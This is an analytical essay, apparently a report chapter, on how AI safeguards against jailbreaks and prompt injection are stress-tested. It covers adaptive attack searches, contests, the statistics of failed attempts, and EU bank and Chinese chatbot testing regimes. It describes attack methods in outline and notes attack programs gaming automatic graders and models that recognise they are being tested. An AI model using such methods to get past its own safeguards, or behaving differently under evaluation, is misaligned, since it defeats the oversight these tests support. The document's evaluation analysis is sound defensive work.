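| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 95% |

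MetaSecAlign, the defence from the opening example, fell from 98% to 4% partly because the adaptive attack could make up to 800 attempts at each task, but real attackers can keep trying too.

The team's online contest largely answers a possible objection from developers that the attackers had unrealistic help. In the team's other experiment, for example, the program attacking the detectors could see how suspicious they rated each attempt, which an ordinary customer usually can't. More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the model reason and act, but didn't know which defence was present, if any. In the 29 combinations of model and defence where the team could compare people with the automated search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting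 alone.

The defences still had some effect. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded in 75% of tasks without added defences, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 72% to 54%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini more often.

They also left out one family of defences because the attack was bound to fail against it in most of their tasks. In these designs the model settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in that text can't change the plan. This protection is closer to what cryptography offers, but it suits only some tasks, because an assistant that has to read an email before it can decide what to do can't plan everything in advance.

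Most of the twelve defences are research projects, although Model Armor is a Google product. The results are therefore better evidence of how people test defences than of how well the leading chatbots resist attack.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

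upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 attempts the bound is about 1%. A popular chatbot might face a million attempts, and at that rate up to 10,000 of them would succeed. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need three million failures in a row. (The same arithmetic produced the 30 million hours of driving that a maker would need to confirm a very low death rate.)

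Counting the attempts takes some care. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a newer version of the filters Anthropic uses, counts queries only from testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the filters, since others may have joined the programme for different purposes. If half of 3,000 recorded queries were ordinary questions, the true bound would be 0.2% rather than 0.1%.

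More seriously, the formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but attackers learn from earlier attempts. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, their attack program's first proposals all failed. Midway through, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a precise attack. A bound calculated from the early failures alone would have been badly wrong.

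After the 300 failures in the example, the attacker's next attempt might use a wording that works 80% of the time. A million more attempts with that wording would succeed about 800,000 times. The 1% bound was correct for attempts like the first 300, but the attacker no longer has any reason to make those.

A low success rate can also mislead when attackers don't learn from earlier attempts, because they can simply try many times. In the human contest, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching. At that rate, 500 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 2,000 have a 98% chance. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but ten independent attempts at Astra's rate would still have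 a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and looks for suspicious accounts, so getting past the refusals may not be enough.

Average success rates also depend on who takes part. Contestants succeeded in 9% of their attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and in 24% when the PromptGuard filter protected it. The filter probably didn't weaken the model. The two versions may have attracted different contestants, or some contestants may have practised on one before trying the other.

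### Hours to the first break

Effort to first break, the amount of work an attacker needs before the first success, avoids much of this trouble because it includes the work the attacker puts into learning. It is also easier to compare with the effort a real attacker could make.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, and found one in every system they tested. They count an attack as successful if it reliably extracts forbidden information that is roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

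Experts needed much longer to get past the newer safeguards, at least for biological misuse, the best-protected subject. They tested two leading systems released six months apart. They got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes because a publicly known method still worked. The second system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

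AISI attributes the fortyfold increase to extra layers of protection, including new refusal training and filters that monitor conversations in real time. It found little sign that greater capability alone makes models more robust. Across the models in a public attack contest, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent models, and the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. The fortyfold increase therefore shows what a determined company can achieve on one subject and shouldn't be used as an estimate for the industry.

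Seven hours is also not much protection against an organised group. At an assumed $200 an hour, the attack would cost $1,400, and the group could then reuse or sell it. A thousand hours would cost $200,000 at the same rate, which would deter many more people. Even so, effort to first break measures only the work needed for the first success, and repeating the attack takes almost no effort unless the company notices and repairs the weakness.

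The time it takes to break a model also depends heavily on who is attacking, so a good test would use several teams. Suppose five teams of similar skill attack the same model. Four break it after 4, 9, 16 and 35 hours, and the fifth gives up after 40. The median is 16 hours, but a fair report would give all five results, because a company that mentioned only the fifth team could truthfully write that experts had found no jailbreak in 40 hours.

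Nasr and colleagues report that the automated search needed a median of 110 queries for its first success against GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON. The search failed in 29% of tasks, and the median excludes those failures, so it makes the attack look easier than it was.

Automation may soon make hours of human work a poor measure of how hard a safeguard is to break. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, testers will need to report computing costs and the number of queries alongside expert time. The number of queries is especially useful to a defender, because thousands of rejected requests from one account are easy to notice.

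### Prizes for breaking Claude

Public contests bring in more attackers than any institute employs. Anthropic ran the best-known ones while developing filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first contest, which tested a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, in this case a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, despite a prize of up to $15,000.

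The prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The challenge had eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak.

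These results are more consistent than they look. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, no breaks in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one break per 1,000 hours. The second contest's rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is within that range. The comparison is rough because the filters changed between the contests, but the first result did not prove that no universal jailbreak existed.

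The contests showed that the filters made universal jailbreaks hard to find, even for hundreds of motivated people. They are weaker evidence of what a criminal could achieve. Someone who wants one answer doesn't need a method that works on ten questions, and a skilled attacker might keep a valuable method rather than hand it over for a prize.

The results also depend on how answers are graded. In the first contest, a language model compared each answer with a list of topics that a good answer should cover. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses eight questions and counts an answer as a success if it earns at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. An answer that earned 49% of that score would count as a failure, though it might still help somebody. Automatic graders can also be fooled. Nasr and colleagues found that an attack program learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase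 many times. AISI also points out that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

### When a bypass counts as a break

The definition mattered in a dispute in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. Fable 5's filters send risky requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that an external bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also reported that Fable 5 had complied with none of the harmful cyber requests that an external partner made using 30 public jailbreak techniques.

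Like the results originally reported for the twelve defences, the second result came from known attacks. The first is better evidence, but if every hour of attack were equally likely to produce a break, it would be consistent with up to three breaks per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand hobbyists who each spent 20 hours could find as many as 60. But some hours are more productive than others. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window".

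SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

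According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the method had exposed none of the model's unusual abilities. At the time of the suspension, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company suggested the method was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

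Anthropic has a good argument about harm, since the bypass adds little danger if an attacker can get the same code from an older model. The argument is weaker as a defence of the safeguard's robustness, because the filter was meant to stop requests like these and didn't. Anthropic says it deliberately set the filter to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon method got no further than this margin. Fable 5 therefore passed a test for universal jailbreaks in the same week that it failed a test for any bypass at all.

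Anthropic later proposed a common scale for such disputes. In the draft, the company scores a cyber jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before other tools could, would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but a reader who wants to know whether a safeguard works also needs the number of low-scoring bypasses.

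In its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top level of the scale, so the statement would be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks at the level below.

### From security theatre to a usable report

Researchers were questioning the value of such tests before most of these took place. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent cases and research and found no agreed definition of red-teaming and no clear account of its role in regulation. They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater", making people feel safer without making them safer. They proposed a set of questions to guide future exercises.

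*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises what the tests cover, objecting that most look for technical flaws in the model, while military and cyber security red teams question the whole plan. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current practice and favours imitating real attacks on complete products. This matters for the largest models too, because attackers face filters, account checks and connected tools as well as the model.

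Safeguard testing has improved since 2024, making it harder to present brief, informal prompting as a serious test. AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025, and in September it explored with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how to adapt the process for disclosing software flaws to cover bypasses of safeguards. Testers now often use scored questions to define success in advance, and the EU's Code of Practice sets expectations for testing time and outside evaluators.

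Anthropic's launch statement for Fable 5 gives the bounty programme's total hours but omits other details a reader needs: how many people took part, how skilled they were and how much they could win. One thousand hours could mean a thousand curious people trying for an hour each, or ten specialists working for two and a half weeks, which would have given them time to learn how the filters behave.

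A useful pass states six things. The examples in the last column are invented:

| What to state | Too vague | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | "Leading experts" | Six people who had each broken at least two commercial models |
| Access | "Extensive access" | The public interface with all filters on, plus the filters' written rules |
| Time | "Rigorous testing" | 120 hours each, with no break |
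| Budget | Nothing | $30,000 of computing time and a $25,000 prize |
| Goal | "No serious jailbreaks" | Detailed answers to at least eight of ten forbidden biology questions |
| Version | "Our latest model" | The model and filters in use on 3 March |

These details let a reader judge whether the test resembles the threat. The invented result would be fairly reassuring about a lone amateur, but much less so about a state laboratory with a year to work on an attack. The report should also give the share of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked, since a filter that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test. If the refusals come from the model rather than a separate filter, readers also need to know whether the model detected that it was being tested.

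None of the six items would reveal a working jailbreak. Describing the filters' rules in full might help an attacker, but stating that the testers had them would not.

### How quickly a result expires

A chatbot's safeguards can change within days. On 1 July, 22 days after the launch, Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale with a new filter. The 1,000 hours of bounty testing covered the earlier filters. Anthropic says the new one blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases and that the remaining answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

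That 99% applies to one technique, and an attacker who learns that it no longer works will modify the technique. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Testing both versions is the right way to handle a patch, because a fix in one place can open a gap elsewhere.

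OpenAI does something similar between models. It ran jailbreaks found in earlier testing against GPT-6 Astra to check that they no longer worked, then attacked the model again with its newest automated attackers. Rerunning old jailbreaks can only catch known weaknesses that have returned, so finding new ones depends on how good the automated attackers are.

A new version may not improve on every measure. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after the originals. Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection, but it gave undesirable answers to simple harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A buyer who relied on the previous model's results would have misjudged the new one on both measures.

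The list of requests a model is meant to refuse can change between versions. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filters often blocked. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June would therefore probably not count as a bypass of the September version. Reported jailbreaks could fall because of better filters or a shorter list of forbidden requests, so a report should date both the list and the model.

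Test results also become outdated when the product stays the same, because attackers get better tools. A model that withstood AISI's experts in late 2025 might have failed against the automated technique they introduced two months later. Providers can't repeat weeks of expert testing after every small update, but automated attacks are cheap enough to run each time. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. A provider could run such a search on every update and repeat the expert testing whenever it changes the safeguards, the model or the list of forbidden requests.

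## Mandatory attack tests for EU banks and fixed question lists for Chinese chatbots

The largest EU banks must regularly let expert attackers spend at least 12 weeks trying to break into their working systems, without telling the staff who defend those systems that it is a test. In China, chatbot companies put sample questions to their models, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of listed risks. Both schemes are more specific than the AI Act about how to run a test. The bank test is far closer to a real attack than the Chinese one, but it has no pass or fail result. A model could meet the Chinese 90% threshold and still be easy to jailbreak.

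### Choosing the bank and planning the attack

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions every year. The most important firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, although regulators can change the interval for a particular firm. In these tests, testers copy the methods of criminals or hostile states that might target the firm. They can trick employees and move from one system to the next, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines only one system.

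*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which closely follow TIBER-EU, a testing framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in 2018. The rules apply to systemically important banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, and the largest insurers and stock exchanges, among others. Authorities can exempt firms whose importance or risks don't justify a test, and can add firms that the thresholds miss.

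Suppose the ECB, the authority for the euro area's most significant banks, chooses a bank for testing. The bank sets up a small control team to manage the test and keep it secret from colleagues. Within six months of the ECB's notification, the team must propose which critical functions, such as payments, to test and explain why it has left others out. Officials called test managers must approve the proposal.

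An outside threat intelligence firm then typically spends about four weeks finding out what a real attacker could learn about the bank. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees, and works out which groups are likely to attack and how. It proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. Together, they must cover disruption of a service, corruption of data and theft of confidential information. One may feature a threat that doesn't exist yet. Officials must approve the intelligence report and the attackers' plan.

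The bank therefore chooses from attack scenarios that an outsider proposes, whereas an AI provider under the Code of Practice writes its own.

### Twelve weeks without warning

The attackers, called the red team, work on the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. They try to reach agreed objectives called flags, which in this example might include gaining the ability to change a payment instruction. They report their progress to the control team and the test managers every week.

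The bank's security staff, the blue team, don't know about the test. The European Commission explains that if they knew, they would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. An AI model that recognises an evaluation causes much the same problem. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), a breach of secrecy can deprive the bank of its attestation, the document confirming that it carried out the test properly. If a bank breaks the testing rules and doesn't correct this, the ECB can also end the test and require a new one.

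Live testing is more realistic than testing a copy of the bank's network, which might lack the forgotten accounts and busy employees that a real attacker would exploit. But a live test can crash a system or expose data, so the control team has to assess the risks beforehand and can suspend the test. The testers may not threaten or bribe employees, so criminals who do might succeed where the testers failed.

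If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account inside the network. Suppose the bank has excellent email filters, but any employee's account gives access to the payment system. Without a leg-up, the testers might spend all 12 weeks trying to get past the filters and never discover the weakness in the payment system. Their report must list every leg-up, so that readers know which barriers the testers overcame without help.

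### From replay to attestation

When the attack ends, the control team tells the security staff what happened, and the red team has four weeks to write its report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the red team and the security staff must also replay it together, step by step. The security staff list the actions they detected, with log entries as evidence. This helps them find out whether a successful attack set off no alarm or one that everybody ignored, because the two problems need different fixes. The two teams also work together on weaknesses found in the test and, where relevant, on issues the red team couldn't test.

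Once officials have checked that both sides' reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of not fixing it. The bank's supervisors assess the results and the plan. DORA requires firms to have their own methods for checking that they have fully fixed each weakness, but the rules don't require the attackers to try again.

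If the bank used all the time allowed, these stages would take about 60 weeks: 26 to settle the scope, four for threat intelligence, 12 for the attack, ten for the replay and eight for the repair plan. Approvals and detailed attack planning would add to that.

The authority then issues the attestation, which gives the test dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack, the documents officials examined and whether the bank used its own employees as attackers, but need not include whether the attackers got in.

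### Who may attack a bank

The bank hires and pays the testers. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The team must also have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Officials can block the contract if the testers don't qualify.

Some firms may use their own employees as attackers if the authority agrees, but the threat intelligence must always come from outside. These firms must hire external testers for every third test, so with a test every three years, nine years can pass between external tests. A mixed team counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement by adding one outsider to its own staff. The significant banks that the ECB supervises must always use external testers.

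In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire testers who don't meet all the experience criteria. It must justify this to officials and reduce the resulting risks, but it still has to carry out the test. This seems better than the Code's exemption for AI providers that can't find a qualified evaluator. A less experienced outsider may still find a weakness, and readers of the results can take the testers' limited experience into account.

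### What the British tests uncovered

The United Kingdom runs a similar programme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests at banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial infrastructure. It reports 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had unpatched systems or weak passwords. Employees stored passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and some help desks did little or nothing to confirm who was calling. Once inside, attackers could move more easily through firms that hadn't separated their critical systems from the rest of the network. Poorly adjusted monitoring also made some firms slow to notice the attack.

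American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* describes these firms as among the most regulated in the world. They probably all have detailed security policies, so checking documents alone would have overrated their security. The article also quotes the regulators as saying their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, which suggests that earlier rounds found similar problems. The tests may cover different firms each year, so this doesn't show that repairs fail.

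The firms also rated their own ability to gather and use threat intelligence, and the scores exceeded their targets in all four areas assessed. These scores cover only one part of a firm's security, so the attack results don't contradict them. But a supervisor who saw only the scores would have had little reason to suspect that employees kept passwords in spreadsheets.

The Bank of England doesn't publish how many tactics failed or how many firms lost control of a critical system, so an outsider can't calculate an attack success rate. Firms taking part in TIBER-EU share their findings anonymously within a trusted community, according to *TIBER-EU*, a short introduction by the Dutch and German central banks. This helps other banks defend themselves, but customers learn very little from it.

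### Why the bank test has no pass mark

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) states that the test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'" and is meant to help the firm learn. If a bank could fail, it would have good reason to hire mediocre attackers, leave its most fragile systems out of scope and refuse to give the attackers leg-ups. Its security staff would have less reason to admit during the replay that they had missed an alarm.

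A bank still has reasons not to be candid, because it has to pay for repairs and the supervisors who read the results also judge it in other ways. The European Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same firm during its test, which should make it easier for the bank to speak openly with them. The long list of British findings is consistent with the argument for candour, but a comparison with similar tests that have a pass mark would be much better evidence.

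Under this approach, the attestation provides almost no evidence of robustness. A bank whose attackers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose attackers reached none, provided both followed the rules and agreed a repair plan. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 1. The useful evidence is in the confidential summary, which lists the flags the attackers did and didn't reach.

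A learning exercise suits a bank because the bank is already operating. Nobody would close a large bank for a year because testers had found a way in, so the bank mainly has to decide what to repair first. Before an AI model goes on the market, somebody has to decide whether to release it. A test without a pass mark can inform that decision, but the provider or a regulator still needs a rule for which results are bad enough to prevent release.

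### Ninety per cent of sampled answers

When a company registers a generative AI service with the Chinese authorities, it assesses the service and submits a report. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cyber security standards committee, TC260, lists 31 risks, including discrimination, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement. It also covers answers about China's political system and history, so the assessment measures compliance with censorship as well as safety.

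Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology compliance website, classes it as a recommended standard and puts the minimum size of the question bank at 2,000 questions. The standard itself, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is meant to support registration and official testing, so a company would be unwise to treat it as optional.

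The pass rate, the share of sampled answers that contain none of the 31 risks, must be at least 90%. It applies to the model's output before any other processing. A filter may then remove some of the unsafe answers, so users may see a smaller share of them than the test finds. A company must also check random samples of training data from each source before and after collecting it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

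A company can't meet these requirements with a model that refuses everything. The 2025 standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others. A good jailbreak disguises a forbidden request, so the rule, read literally, would require the model to answer it, although an unsafe answer would still count against the pass rate.

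### What a question list measures well

A list of 2,000 questions covers many subjects that a small team of attackers might never try. If a company divided the questions evenly, each of the 31 risks would get about 65. The company can put the same questions to two versions of its model and see which does better. Comparing companies is harder, because each writes its own questions and some may write easier ones than others.

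The result can be very informative about how a model handles questions like those in the bank. Suppose a company samples 1,000 answers. A model that gives safe answers 92% of the time would pass about 99% of such tests, and one that does so 88% of the time would pass about 3%. A pass is more than 30 times as likely from the better model. But if the claim is that the model resists jailbreaks, and the list contains none, weak models could pass about as often as strong ones, and the ratio would be close to 1.

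An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. If each risk had the same number of questions, a model could answer every question on three of the 31 risks unsafely and still score 90.3%. Scoring each risk separately would reveal this, but the test would need more questions for each score to be as precise as the overall one.

The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to biological weapons and malware, but only in its general provisions, outside the list, and it sets no pass rate for them. A frontier model's most serious risks might therefore have little effect on its score.

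### Training to the list

The 2025 standard suggests that companies use the question bank to improve the model and then test it again. This can make the product safer, because people who ask those questions will get better answers. But if the same questions appear in the assessment, the score is less useful, because the model may have learned to handle particular wordings, much as Volkswagen's engines were clean on one published speed profile.

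The standard also suggests updating the bank continuously, which helps only if the company scores the new questions separately. Suppose the company replaces 200 of its 2,000 questions. If the model answers 99% of the old questions safely but only 60% of the new, unseen ones, its overall score is still 95.1%, well above the pass mark.

The standard defines a question bank as a set of questions that can make "the target model" produce risky answers. Once the model has been trained to answer a question safely, that question no longer meets the definition, so a company that followed the definition would have to keep looking for new attacks. However, companies that mainly want to register their chatbots have more reason to keep the old questions.

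Companies that make models, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard alongside universities and government bodies. These companies know what is technically feasible, but they also benefit from a standard that is easy to meet. CSET, which published an English translation, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

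A high score on a known list is weak evidence about new attacks, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they attacked twelve defences. A fair study of Chinese chatbots would take registered models that had passed, attack them with jailbreaks from outside their question banks and compare the success rate with the rate against models that hadn't passed.

### The two schemes side by side

| | EU bank test | Chinese chatbot test |
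|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attack? | An outside firm proposes scenarios, the bank selects and officials approve | The company writes questions on 31 listed risks |
| Who pays? | The bank | The company, which assesses itself |
| Does the defender know? | The control team does, but the security staff don't | Yes |
| Is there a pass mark? | No | At least 90% of sampled answers |
| What follows a bad result? | A repair plan, while the bank stays open | The company can improve the model and test again |

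The tested company pays in both schemes, but a chatbot company has more reason to want a good result. A bank gains little from a test that finds few weaknesses, because its attestation doesn't depend on the result. A chatbot company needs a particular score, and it also writes the questions and runs the assessment. Officials or outside testers can also use the Chinese standard, and their results would be more reliable if they kept some of their questions secret.

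The Chinese test is much cheaper to repeat. A company could run 2,000 questions after every update, whereas a bank normally takes its test only every three years because of the cost, according to the European Central Bank.

A list could also help testers decide when expert attacks are worthwhile. De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank's *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* advises firms to have basic security in place first, so that the test yields a manageable number of findings. Likewise, a provider whose model fails against well-known jailbreaks should fix those weaknesses before paying specialists to look for new ones.

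### Applying the bank test to a frontier model

Leg-ups would transfer easily to chatbot testing. A chatbot may have an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter. If testers can't get past the input filter after a week, the provider could switch it off for them and let them attack the model behind it. They would learn whether the model and output filter are also strong barriers, which matters if someone later finds a way around the input filter.

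Secrecy would carry over only partly to AI tests. AI providers employ people who look for suspicious accounts and block them. A covert test would show whether these staff notice a patient attacker who spreads requests over 50 accounts. If they knew the date of the test, they might do this better than usual. But the model itself may still recognise that it is being tested.

Attacking a live chatbot is in some ways safer than attacking a live bank, because a successful jailbreak normally produces text that only the tester sees and doesn't affect other customers. The danger increases when the model is an agent that can act on outside systems, as in the Mythos 5 incident, so those tests need a closed environment. Testers also need a separate copy of the model if they want to remove the filters or retrain it, because they can't do that on a service that millions of people are using.

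Jailbreaks are also harder to repair. If testers find a password in a spreadsheet, the bank can change it and delete the file. The root cause of a jailbreak is often less clear, so a provider's repair plan would need to include a new attack by people who know about the repair. The banking rules don't require such an attack.

The timetable would have to change completely. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, so a test with the banks' minimum attack period would have ended just as its results became outdated. A provider could instead keep a team of testers under contract and give them each new version during development, so they wouldn't have to restart their preparation and background research each time.

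Finding those testers would be difficult. Suppose the EU wanted a three-person team to spend 12 weeks on each of the Code's four compulsory risks for ten flagship models a year. That is 1,440 person-weeks, or about 32 people working 45 weeks a year. The AI Office has only slightly more people in its whole evaluation unit, but an industry of this size could afford them. Experience is the bigger obstacle, because the banking rules require a team's manager to have five years of it and ChatGPT has been public for only four. Regulators writing a rule for AI testers would have to base it on what applicants had already broken, including in other areas of security, and accept that some of the best would have worked in the field for only a short time.
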